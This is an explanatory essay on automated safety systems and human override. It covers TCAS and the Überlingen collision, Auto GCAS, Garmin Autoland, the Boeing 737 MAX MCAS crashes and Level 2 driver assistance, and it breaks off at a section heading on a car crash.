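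| 8 | | TCAS calls for a faster climb |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

According to the BFU's transcript, one crew member in the Tupolev pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. Another replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The crew kept descending, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died in the collision.

The Boeing's descent alone would probably have been enough to prevent the collision. It reached a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute about 14 seconds after the first instruction. If it had held that rate, it would have been roughly 700 feet lower when the two paths crossed, and the Tupolev would have passed above it by staying level.

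The BFU gave two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew followed his instruction instead of the TCAS advisory. The investigators also blamed Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, which for years had tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

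The rules on TCAS, which BFU found incomplete and partly contradictory, were another cause. Russian officials told DW that their pilots were expected to consider both the controller's instructions and those from TCAS before deciding for themselves, while European officials insisted that TCAS took priority. Two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people had already nearly collided in January 2001, after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) puts the gap between them at 35 feet.

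The Russian position is risky for TCAS because the system gives coordinated instructions to two crews who cannot confer. A pilot who weighs an instruction and rejects it may fly into the path of one who obeys. The position would be sensible for most other decision support. A doctor with two conflicting recommendations, for example, should weigh them. The investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, called TCAS "semi-automatic" and said its design allowed no procedure except following the instruction. A pilot who follows it carries out the action but has almost no part in choosing it.

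### What changed after the collision

ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, consulted its member states on stronger and clearer procedures. Under ICAO's procedures, pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may depart from the advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, windshear or the ground take precedence. ICAO also cautions that an aircraft the pilot can see may not be the one that triggered the advisory. Controllers must not try to redirect an aircraft once its pilot has reported a TCAS manoeuvre.

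Engineers also changed the software. At Überlingen, both aircraft were descending while TCAS kept instructing one crew to climb and the other to descend. According to the FAA, version 7.1 is better at reversing its instructions in such a "vertical chase", so it can change a crew's instruction from descend to climb if the other aircraft is also descending. It also replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", because the old wording did not make clear enough that pilots had to reduce their rate of climb or descent.

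### How often pilots follow the instruction

Pilots may not follow a rule even when it is clear. Michalski and Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. The data covered over nine million flight hours and contained 1,256 initial resolution advisories, or about one for every 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about once a decade.

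The researchers studied the 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and judged the pilots' responses in two ways. The strict method checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed by the eighth second. The lenient method allowed for reaction time, the limit on acceleration and what the aircraft was doing beforehand. The table leaves out advisories they could not assess.

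| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak, or no response | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The strict method misclassifies some pilots who are following TCAS instructions. A pilot in level flight who responds exactly as the standard expects needs 8.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, and so narrowly fails. An aircraft that is climbing fast when TCAS instructs the pilot to level off may still be rising eight seconds later, and the strict method counts this as the opposite response even if the pilot is already slowing the climb. The 34% is therefore not the share of pilots who disobeyed TCAS.

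The poor results for "climb" and "descend" are harder to excuse. At most about a third of pilots followed these instructions correctly, by either method and whether the researchers checked after 8, 12 or 16 seconds. By the lenient method, nearly a quarter showed no measurable response after eight seconds. The closest encounters suggest that following the instruction keeps aircraft farther apart. After an instruction to descend, the aircraft passed an average of 407 feet apart vertically when the pilot followed it, 295 feet when the response was too weak and 60 feet when the pilot went the other way. These averages come from only 18 encounters, including two in which the pilot went the other way.

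The study did not investigate the pilots' reasons. A common explanation, that pilots at low altitude can see the other aircraft and judge that they don't need to move, doesn't cover the many who failed to follow instructions at high altitude. Lack of practice may contribute. The *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots train for the more demanding instructions, such as climbing through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time. In the radar study, airline pilots complied more often than business jet pilots, 59% against 40% by the lenient method.

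Older figures are not directly comparable. Fortune (2015) reported an earlier EUROCONTROL study in which roughly 25% of pilots failed to take the right evasive action, rising to 36% for follow-up alarms. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average but complied fully in only 68% of experimental runs, so the compliance rate can depend heavily on how it is measured.

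Blajev and Drozdowski, in *TCAS RA not followed*, give an estimate that TCAS still cuts the risk of mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and say that better compliance would cut it further. But Michalski and Drozdowski examined two weeks of airline flights and found that TCAS was out of service, switched off or not installed on 1.4% of them. On another 0.6%, it was set to warn of traffic without giving instructions, probably by mistake in most cases.

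### Letting the autopilot follow TCAS

Airbus's autopilot/flight director TCAS function is a way to improve compliance without relying on pilots to react quickly. On aircraft that have it, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre when an advisory comes. If the autopilot is off, guidance bars on the pilot's display show how to fly it by hand. The pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any time. The function turns decision support into decision automation with an override, but the method for choosing the manoeuvre stays the same.

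According to 50SkyShades, Airbus put the automatic response on the A380 and A350 partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. A separate function, TCAS Alert Prevention, reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace. In the EUROCONTROL data, 65% of first advisories were instructions to level off, typically because an aircraft was rapidly approaching its assigned altitude while another flew at the next level, 1,000 feet away. The pilot often intended to level off at the assigned altitude anyway. If the autopilot slows the climb or descent earlier, TCAS is less likely to predict a collision.

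Automatic flying may not help with every instruction. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, an automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with instructions to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have taken over because climbing towards the other aircraft looked wrong, even though TCAS had calculated that it was safer.

A function like this on the Tupolev might have prevented the Überlingen collision, because the autopilot would have started to climb. But a crew that believed it had to obey the controller could still have disconnected the autopilot and descended. Automatic flying compensates for slow or weak reactions better than for a deliberate decision to do something else, so the rule on whether to follow the controller or the avoidance system would still have mattered.

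### How Auto GCAS recovers a fighter

Fighter pilots can fly a sound aircraft into the ground. A tight turn can drain blood from the brain and make the pilot faint, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a spoken warning. The pilot may also lose track of which way is up or concentrate too hard on a target. Weber (2024) writes in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that these crashes into the ground account for 26% of F-16 aircraft losses but 75% of pilot deaths.

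Auto GCAS uses satellite positioning and a digital map of the terrain. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the software compares the ground around the aircraft with its projected path and starts a recovery "at the last instant". It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

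An invented example shows how late this can be. A fighter is diving at 250 metres per second at an angle of 30 degrees, so it loses 125 metres of height each second. Suppose that rolling upright takes 1.5 seconds, that the aircraft then pulls up with a net acceleration of 4 g, and that the engineers want 100 metres to spare:

- Height lost while rolling: 1.5 × 125 ≈ 190 m
- Radius of the pull-up: 250² ÷ (4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,590 m
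- Height lost in the pull-up: 1,590 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 210 m
- Height at which recovery must start: 190 + 210 + 100 = 500 m

At 500 metres, the aircraft is four seconds from the ground. A warning that gave the pilot five seconds to react would have to sound at about 1,125 metres. Pilots training for ground attack often dive through that height on purpose and pull up unprompted, so many of those warnings would be false alarms. An automatic system can wait until almost any conscious pilot who was aware of the ground would already have pulled up.

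The developers of Auto GCAS required it first to do no harm, then to avoid impeding the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. This order makes sense because the software runs on thousands of flights in which the pilot needs no help. A violent pull-up at the wrong moment could send an aircraft into another in its formation, and pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Ranking collision prevention last means accepting that the system will sometimes fail to prevent a crash, for example when its data may be unreliable.

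The pilot can override the recovery but does not need to approve it, according to Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s Seven Years Ahead* (2020), a text sponsored by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The F-35 version adds a prompt for the pilot to act and takes control if there is no response, according to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*.

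### The pilots it saved, and the crashes it cannot prevent

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots as of August 2026. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied country who fainted in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system detected an imminent crash and rolled the aircraft upright.

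A developer's count of the crashes its own system prevented deserves some suspicion, because nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise. The late trigger makes these claims more believable, because a pilot who is still heading for the ground at the last moment for a recovery probably cannot save the aircraft. But calculating a success rate would also require a count of equipped aircraft that crashed into the ground anyway. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes is better read as an estimate of its potential.

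Auto GCAS is meant for an undamaged aircraft about to hit the ground. It cannot restart an engine or repair a broken control surface, and its terrain map may not include a newly built mast. It also does not prevent collisions with other aircraft. Weber reports that the same developers have built an automatic system for that purpose, Auto ACAS, and combined the two. By his figures, about three-quarters of F-16 losses would remain even if Auto GCAS prevented every crash it was designed for.

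### An automatic landing that the pilots allowed to continue

Garmin's Autoland extends automatic recovery from a few seconds to the rest of the flight. It takes over a light aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly, perhaps because of a heart attack. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself. It chooses an airport, taking account of fuel, weather and terrain, then flies there, broadcasts what it is doing, lands and stops.

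AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that a Beechcraft King Air B200 landed near Denver on 20 December 2025 in the system's first real use. Autoland was designed for emergencies in which the pilot is incapacitated, but neither of the two pilots on board was. AIN quotes Garmin's confirmation of the landing.

The aircraft had lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. At that height, lack of oxygen can make a pilot confused and then unconscious within minutes. According to The Air Current, the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that an emergency descent and Autoland had started automatically, as designed. Autoland flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport while broadcasting "pilot incapacitation" over the radio.

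The title of AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* is slightly misleading. According to the operator, the pilots decided to leave the system on but did not start it. The operator told King Air Magazine that they monitored the system, tried to communicate as far as it allowed and were ready to take back control if anything went wrong. This is their employer's account, but the decision seems reasonable. A pilot short of oxygen may be unable to tell that her judgement is failing, so letting a working system land the aircraft is safer than trusting her sense that she is fine.

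In the terms of the boiler example, the King Air's system acted unless somebody vetoed it, and the pilots had enough time to do so. They also had a fair idea of what it was about to do, unlike the pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, who had not been told what their aircraft would do. The false message about incapacitation is still worth correcting, because controllers who hear it will assume that nobody on board can take instructions.

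### Why people follow TCAS but Auto GCAS acts alone

Part of the difference is time. TCAS usually leaves at least 15 seconds, enough for an alert pilot to respond. In the fighter example, only four seconds remained when recovery had to begin. Airliners also normally have two pilots, who are unlikely to faint at the same time. Many fighters have one pilot and manoeuvre hard enough to cause fainting.

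An airliner cannot wait until the last instant to avoid a collision, because it turns and climbs slowly and its passengers may not be wearing seat belts. Albright reports that nine passengers and two crew members were seriously injured in the near-collision over Japan. TCAS therefore has to act early, which produces more false alarms because the other aircraft may still turn away or level off on its own. Auto GCAS can avoid many false alarms by waiting, because the ground does not move and a fighter can pull up hard.

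Other traffic also makes automation harder, because the right manoeuvre for an airliner depends on what the other crew does, and a third aircraft may be nearby. A pilot may learn from the radio that the other aircraft is about to turn, which is information TCAS lacks. But acting on it can defeat the coordination between the two aircraft, and ICAO's rules now rarely allow it. If pilots are supposed to obey TCAS almost every time, their judgement is a weak reason to make them fly the manoeuvre by hand.

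The Flight Safety Foundation quotes FAA guidance that a crew who do not respond to an advisory effectively take responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart. This guidance clarifies the pilot's duty but does not speed up the response. Pilots seldom fly "climb" and "descend" advisories correctly, so an autopilot that starts the manoeuvre while the pilot watches seems the better default for aircraft that can have one. The pilot should be able to override the autopilot in response to a stall, a ground warning or a manoeuvre that is plainly going wrong.

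## The Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots were not told what the aircraft would do

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. Unlike Auto GCAS, which takes over only when a pilot has almost no time left, MCAS intervened in an ordinary climb with a conscious crew at the controls. The pilots could stop it with switches within easy reach, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual, and the first crew did not know it existed.

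### What MCAS moved, and why Boeing added it

Two surfaces on the tail, the elevator and the larger horizontal stabiliser, raise and lower an airliner's nose. The pilot moves the elevator by pushing or pulling the control column, and adjusts, or "trims", the stabiliser with a thumb switch on the control wheel until the aircraft holds its attitude without constant pressure on the column. The 737's stabiliser pivots through about 17 degrees, marked as 17 units, and a lower number means more nose-down trim.

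The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), they add lift ahead of the wing. This tends to raise the nose and makes the column easier to pull as the aircraft nears a stall. MCAS countered this by trimming the nose down. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, Boeing added it for certification reasons. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps (the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing) fully retracted.

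Boeing first designed MCAS for fast, tight turns. It activated only when the aircraft's measured acceleration and angle of attack were both high, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to slower flight, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much, and dropped the acceleration requirement.

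The Indonesian investigators, known as KNKT, set out how the final version worked in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019):

1. Each of two flight control computers read the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side of the aircraft. Only one of them ran MCAS on any given flight, and they took turns.
2. If that one sensor's reading passed a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down.
3. Once the reading fell far enough, MCAS returned the stabiliser to where it had been.
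4. If the pilot pressed the trim switch, MCAS stopped and reset. Five seconds later, if the reading was still high, it started again.

No step in this sequence compared the two sensors, so one faulty sensor was enough to trigger MCAS if it was on the side in use that day. The fourth step was based on the assumption that a pilot who trimmed at all would trim all the way back to balance. A pilot who pressed the switch only briefly would recover a little of the lost trim but also re-arm MCAS, which could then remove another 2.5 units.

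On all 737s, pulling the control column back normally stops the stabiliser from trimming the nose down, so a pilot can instinctively halt unwanted trim without knowing its cause. Boeing also disabled this simpler protection whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back.

### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the false reading set off MCAS and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The crew set two switches on the centre console to "cutout", which removes power from the stabiliser's motor. When they restored the power, MCAS started again, so they cut the power again and trimmed with a hand-turned wheel until they landed.

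The same aircraft left Jakarta the next morning with a different crew and 189 people on board.

| Time after take-off | What the flight recorders show |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The stick shaker is already on. Warnings that the two pilots' speeds and altitudes disagree soon follow |
| 1:53 | The flaps are fully up. MCAS runs for 10 seconds and moves the trim from 6.1 to 3.8 units |
| 2:01 | The captain calls for some flap, which keeps MCAS from running once the flaps are out |
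| 4:47 | The flaps are up again and MCAS resumes. The captain counters each activation |
| 10:08 | The captain asks the first officer to take over |
| 10:20 | MCAS runs for 8 seconds, from 5.4 to 3.4 units. The first officer trims back for 1 second |
| 10:47 | MCAS runs for 8 seconds, down to 1.3 units. The first officer is pulling with a force of 82 lb |
| 11:03 | MCAS runs for 4 seconds, down to 0.3 units. The pull reaches 93 lb |
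| 11:14 | The recording ends |

After the pilots retracted the flaps a second time, the recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands in six and a half minutes, about one every 15 seconds, and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. The captain mostly kept the trim above 5 units, although MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than he could. On one occasion MCAS lowered the trim by 1.5 units in six seconds, and he needed eight seconds on the switch to reverse the change.

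Nothing in KNKT's excerpts from the cockpit recording suggests that the captain explained any of this when he handed over control. In the last 54 seconds, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 24 seconds, and the first officer trimmed it back up for only 10.

The crew had many other things to deal with. The first officer spent several minutes finding and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which was a real fault but not the fatal one. Air traffic control gave the crew eight heading instructions in about five minutes. The crew never identified the problem as a runaway stabiliser, the fault that the cut-out switches are there to address.

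### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and how to counter it. The Ethiopian Airlines crew had this information, which the Lion Air crew had lacked, and they used it. The table measures time from the first MCAS activation and follows the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

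| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| −1:16 | Shortly after take-off the left sensor fails and soon reads 74.5 degrees, while the right one reads about 15. The stick shaker starts |
| 0:00 | MCAS runs for 9 seconds and moves the trim from 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 0:14 | The captain trims up for 2 seconds, to 2.3 units |
| 0:22 | MCAS starts again and runs for about 7 seconds |
| 0:28 | The captain trims up for 9 seconds, back to 2.3 units |
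| 0:38 | At the first officer's suggestion, the crew switch off the stabiliser's power |
| 0:43 | MCAS commands more nose-down trim, but the stabiliser does not move |
| 1:21 | The speed passes 340 knots and the overspeed warning starts |
| 1:47 | The first officer offers to trim by hand, then reports that it isn't working |
| 3:11 | With the power back on, the crew try the autopilot and make two short trim inputs |
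| 3:21 | MCAS runs for 5 seconds, from 2.3 to 1.0 units |
| 3:44 | The recordings end, with the nose more than 40 degrees down |

The cut-out switches cut power to the electric trim, as designed, but could not undo the trim that MCAS had already applied. The stabiliser stayed at 2.3 units, half its setting before the first activation. Without power, the captain's thumb switch didn't work, so only the hand wheel could move the stabiliser. The wheel is hard to turn at high speed, especially while the pilots are pulling on the column, because the air pressing on the tail resists the movement.

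For two and a half minutes the crew held the nose up with an average pull of 94 lb (43 kg). The nose rose when both men pulled and dropped when only one did. They presumably restored power to the electric trim because they could not keep pulling that hard. But their two short trim inputs re-armed MCAS, which ran five seconds later. Their greatest pull in the final dive, which the Ethiopian report gives as 110 lb in one place and 180 lb in another, was not enough to pull the aircraft out.

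MCAS could not run while a pilot held the trim switch, and it stayed off for five seconds after he let go. At the rate the Lion Air captain achieved, about 12 more seconds on the switch would have brought the Ethiopian aircraft back to 4.6 units, and the crew could then have cut power to the electric trim with the aircraft in balance. Boeing's instructions after the first crash presented using the electric trim before cutting it off as an option, but on this flight it was essential.

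### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing considered a false MCAS activation when it assessed the design. It reasoned that a crew would feel the nose drop, pull back, trim against it and, if the trouble continued, follow the usual steps for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing therefore judged that the fault was not dangerous enough to require a second sensor, which in effect made the pilots the backup.

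US certification guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond to such a fault within about four seconds. KNKT accepted that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with industry guidance but found that they were wrong. Boeing had some warning of this before it increased MCAS's authority. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), prepared by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic.

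The recorder data from the two aircraft are closer to the test pilot's experience than to the guidance. The Lion Air captain first used his trim switch 11 seconds after MCAS started, and the Ethiopian captain after 14 seconds. The pilots took longer to work out that the trim was the problem than to react to it. The Ethiopian captain was already pulling on the control column with a force of about 90 lb by the time he used the switch.

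The assessment also treated the false activation too much in isolation, although the same sensor fed other systems. On the Ethiopian flight, the sensor's error set off the stick shaker, made the captain's speed and altitude read too low, and helped to disconnect the autopilot. Later the overspeed warning sounded while the stick shaker was still warning of a stall.

Airlines save money if pilots can move to a new model without simulator training, and Boeing designed the MAX to make that possible. The Ethiopian captain's training in the differences between the old 737 and the new one was a computer-based course. MCAS therefore served a partly commercial goal, because it made the MAX handle like an aircraft its pilots already knew. Explaining MCAS would have made the two models look less alike. The regulator, the FAA, did not correct this, and according to Business Jet Traveler, the House committee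 concluded that the agency had missed its own chances to change the course of the programme.

### What a usable override needs

In principle, pilots could override MCAS at any moment with the thumb switch, the cut-out switches and the hand wheel. But an override works only if they know about the system, recognise that it is acting and are physically able to undo what it has done in the time available.

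The Lion Air crew did not know about MCAS. They could still have used the cut-out switches, as the crew before them had, because the procedure for a runaway stabiliser does not require knowing the cause. But a pilot who has never heard of MCAS has no reason to expect the trim to start again five seconds after he has corrected it, and the captain could tell his first officer only that something was wrong.

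No light or message on either aircraft indicated that MCAS was running. The trim wheels turned, but they also turn during normal flight, and MCAS moved them intermittently, whereas a classic runaway stabilizer would turn them continuously. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed to the source. Boeing had intended the MAX to have this alert, but it did not work on the Lion Air aircraft, so the crew of the flight before the crash could not report it to the mechanics.

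The time a crew has to work out a problem depends on its workload as well as on the length of the flight. Lion Air 610 flew for more than eleven minutes, but its crew spent much of that time talking on the radio, working through the checklist and dealing with the next activation. The Independent reports that on the previous flight, a third pilot travelling on the flight deck helped to solve the problem. He did not have to fly the aircraft or answer the controller, so he was free to watch and think.

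The Ethiopian crew knew more and found the right switches in 38 seconds, which is quick in the circumstances, but they eventually could not physically control the aircraft. KNKT's simulator tests had already shown how this could happen. After two full activations without counteracting trim, one participant described the column as "too heavy". An elevator can hold the nose up against a moderately mistrimmed stabiliser, but the stabiliser is larger, and the force the pilot needs grows with speed. An override that works only when used early is a poor one, because people tend to try other things first.

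### The case against the mechanics and the crews

Mistakes by people outside Boeing contributed to both accidents. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that KNKT listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash. Several had nothing to do with Boeing.

The replacement sensor came from a repair shop in Florida. Investigators found that the shop's test instrument had a mode that subtracted a fixed angle from its readings. If a technician accidentally left it in that mode, both of the sensor's outputs could get the same error and still pass the final check. The installation test should have caught the error. When investigators fitted a sensor with a deliberate 33-degree error to another MAX, the test exposed it immediately. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) reports that photographs offered as a record of the test in Denpasar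 did not show the accident aircraft.

The crew who landed safely in Jakarta did not mention the stick shaker or their use of the cut-out switches in their report. A full report might have kept the aircraft on the ground, or at least helped the next crew learn what had worked. The next crew also had documented weaknesses. In 2013, an instructor wrote that the first officer "tends fixation so awareness less". On the accident flight, the first officer took more than three and a half minutes to find the airspeed checklist after the captain first called for its steps.

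The dispute over the Ethiopian accident was sharper. Ethiopia's final report blamed MCAS and called its activation unrecoverable. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, took the unusual step of publishing its own comments because Ethiopia had left them out of the report (NTSB, 2022). It agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered with proper crew management under the existing procedures. French investigators also criticized the report, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The main evidence for their view is that the engines stayed near take-off power throughout, which let the speed build up until the crew could not turn the trim wheel.

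The Ethiopian data partly explain why the crew did not reduce power. The false sensor reading had also cut off valid commands to the autothrottle, which would normally have adjusted the power, and the crew received no explicit alert about this. However, both pilots remarked on the speed, and they could still have pulled the thrust levers back themselves.

The two sides also disagreed about what the crew had been told. The NTSB called the finding on missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every MAX operator four months before the crash. But Aviation Week notes that regulators required airlines to pass on instructions and did not require formal training. The captain had 103 hours on the MAX, and the first officer had 361 hours of flying in total. Reading a bulletin is not much preparation for recognising the fault at low altitude with the control column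 shaking.

The American and Ethiopian investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Americans thought a bird had most likely knocked off its vane, while the Ethiopians pointed to earlier electrical faults and to witnesses who had found no dead bird. The cause matters for maintenance but hardly for the design, because angle-of-attack sensors stick out into the airflow and some will fail for one reason or another.

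The NTSB is probably right that a crew could have recovered flight 302. Yet only one of the three crews in these reports who met a false activation landed, and it had an extra pilot to help. Blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the controls, but Boeing had wrongly assumed that ordinary crews would handle this fault reliably. The mechanics and the previous Lion Air crew let a faulty sensor reach the next flight, but they were not responsible for a design that let one faulty sensor move the stabiliser.

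### What Boeing changed

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. Boeing described the main changes to MCAS in a statement on the Lion Air report. Regulators also required simulator training for pilots and a working alert for when the sensors disagree.

| Change | Effect on a false reading | Need it meets |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS runs only if both sensors agree | MCAS stays off | None, because there is nothing to override |
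| It activates only once in response to a false reading | The pilot corrects it once, not 26 times | Time |
| The pilot can always overcome its limit with the column | The elevator can still raise the nose | Physical authority |
| Manuals and training cover MCAS | The pilot knows what it does and has practised stopping it | Knowledge, and some help with recognising it |
| The sensor alert works | The crew and the mechanics can see where the fault lies | A recognisable sign |

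Comparing the sensors is the most important change. Their readings differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by 59 degrees at one point on the Ethiopian flight, so the new software would have kept MCAS off both times. Comparing two sensors can't reveal which one is wrong, but that hardly matters here because the fallback is to leave MCAS off, and pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it as long as they stay away from a stall.

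The other changes matter if the comparison misses a fault, for example because ice has jammed both sensors at the same false angle. MCAS could still act, but only once, and the pilot could hold the nose up by pulling back, even before working out the cause. Almost any pilot would pull back first, so Boeing restored part of the protection it had removed when it disabled the column cut-out.

Boeing said that the new software would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident "from ever happening again". This seems fair for MCAS, but the changes to it did not stop one failed sensor from setting off the stick shaker and corrupting one pilot's speed and altitude readings. A crew could still face a confusing few minutes after take-off, though without the stabiliser pushing the nose down.

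## Cars that assist the driver and cars that drive

Airline pilots train for years to supervise an autopilot, but the owner of a new car can turn on a driving automation feature from the touchscreen without any training, and she may not be sure whether she has to supervise it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, which are easiest to tell apart by who must watch the road.

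| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road | What happens at the system's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes in an emergency | The driver | The driver is already driving |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver | The driver takes over at once |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver | The driver takes over at once |
| 3 | Drives within set limits | The car | The car asks the user to take over |
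| 4 | Drives within set limits | The car | The car brings itself to a safe stop |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | The car | The car brings itself to a safe stop |

The set limits can include the type of road, speed, weather and time of day. At Level 2 the driver judges whether conditions suit the system, while a Level 3 or Level 4 system has to detect whether they are within its limits. A car that can cross a city and stop at traffic lights by itself is still at Level 2 if its driver has to watch the road, because the levels do not measure skill.

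### Answering for what the car selects

A Level 2 system combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. Many times a second, the software selects a steering angle and a speed and applies them without waiting for the driver's approval. This is decision automation, with the driver supervising.

*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in a case about Tesla's Autopilot, records that a Level 2 driver "must still brake, accelerate, and steer just as if the system is not engaged". This is impossible if taken literally, because the driver and the software cannot both steer. In practice, the driver holds the wheel, watches the road and overrules the software when it makes a mistake. A driver who never intervenes contributes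 nothing to the steering by Douer and Meyer's measure, but is still responsible for all of it.

The driver may also have very little time to react. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane at 100 km/h, and the software turns it 2 degrees off course. The car drifts sideways at almost 1 metre per second and has 0.85 metres of room on each side, so it starts to cross the line in about 0.9 seconds. A driver with his hands on the wheel and his eyes on the road might correct this in time, but one who has to look up first probably won't.

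### Whether drivers keep watching

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies that compared Level 2 with manual driving, with 1,482 participants in total. Nineteen of the studies took place on roads and 22 in simulators. The paper divided each difference by how much the measurement normally varies, so that different measurements could be compared on one scale. On this scale, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the table, a positive number means a higher value at Level 2.

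| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | No |
| Looking away from the road | +0.51 | Yes |
| Other activities, all studies | +0.28 | Yes |
| Other activities, in simulators | +0.76 | Yes |
| Other activities, on roads | +0.11 | No |

A difference of 0.51 means that the average driver at Level 2 looks away from the road roughly as much as a manual driver at the 70th percentile. Some of those glances were at the instrument panel, which a driver supervising the system might have good reason to check, but glances elsewhere off the road also increased. This is the firmest of the results, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that unpublished studies had distorted it.

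The result for other activities, such as texting or using the radio, is much weaker than Vasta and Biondi's abstract suggests. It comes mainly from three simulator samples, and the seven road samples show no clear effect. People may take more liberties in a simulator, where a crash cannot hurt them. But the road studies may have missed some of the problem, because habits take time to form. In one, ten drivers used Level 2 for four weeks and handled their phones more only in the second half. Vasta and Biondi also warn that an experimenter rode in the car in all but one of the studies, which would encourage good behaviour. But an experimenter can hardly have ridden along in the studies in their table that recorded drivers for up to a year.

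Average workload may have been similar because watching software for mistakes is work too, even when the car steers and brakes. When participants had a second task in both conditions, they rated manual driving as clearly more demanding than Level 2 (a difference of 0.58), but without a second task they rated the two about the same. Level 2 may therefore feel easier mainly to people who are doing something else, which would give drivers a reason to do so.

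None of this shows how many crashes result. After studying Nissan and BMW cars, the IIHS reported in 2024 that it had found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Automatic emergency braking, which leaves the driving to the driver except in an emergency, has a much better record of preventing them.

Manufacturers' own figures can make Level 2 systems look safer than they are, because drivers use them mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway. Suppose there is one crash per million kilometres on motorways and three on other roads, and that a Level 2 system has no effect on safety. If motorways account for 90% of the distance driven with the system on but only 30% of the distance driven manually, there will be 1.2 crashes per million kilometres with the system on and 2.4 with manual driving, so the system will appear to halve the crash rate.

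### The crash on Card Sound Road

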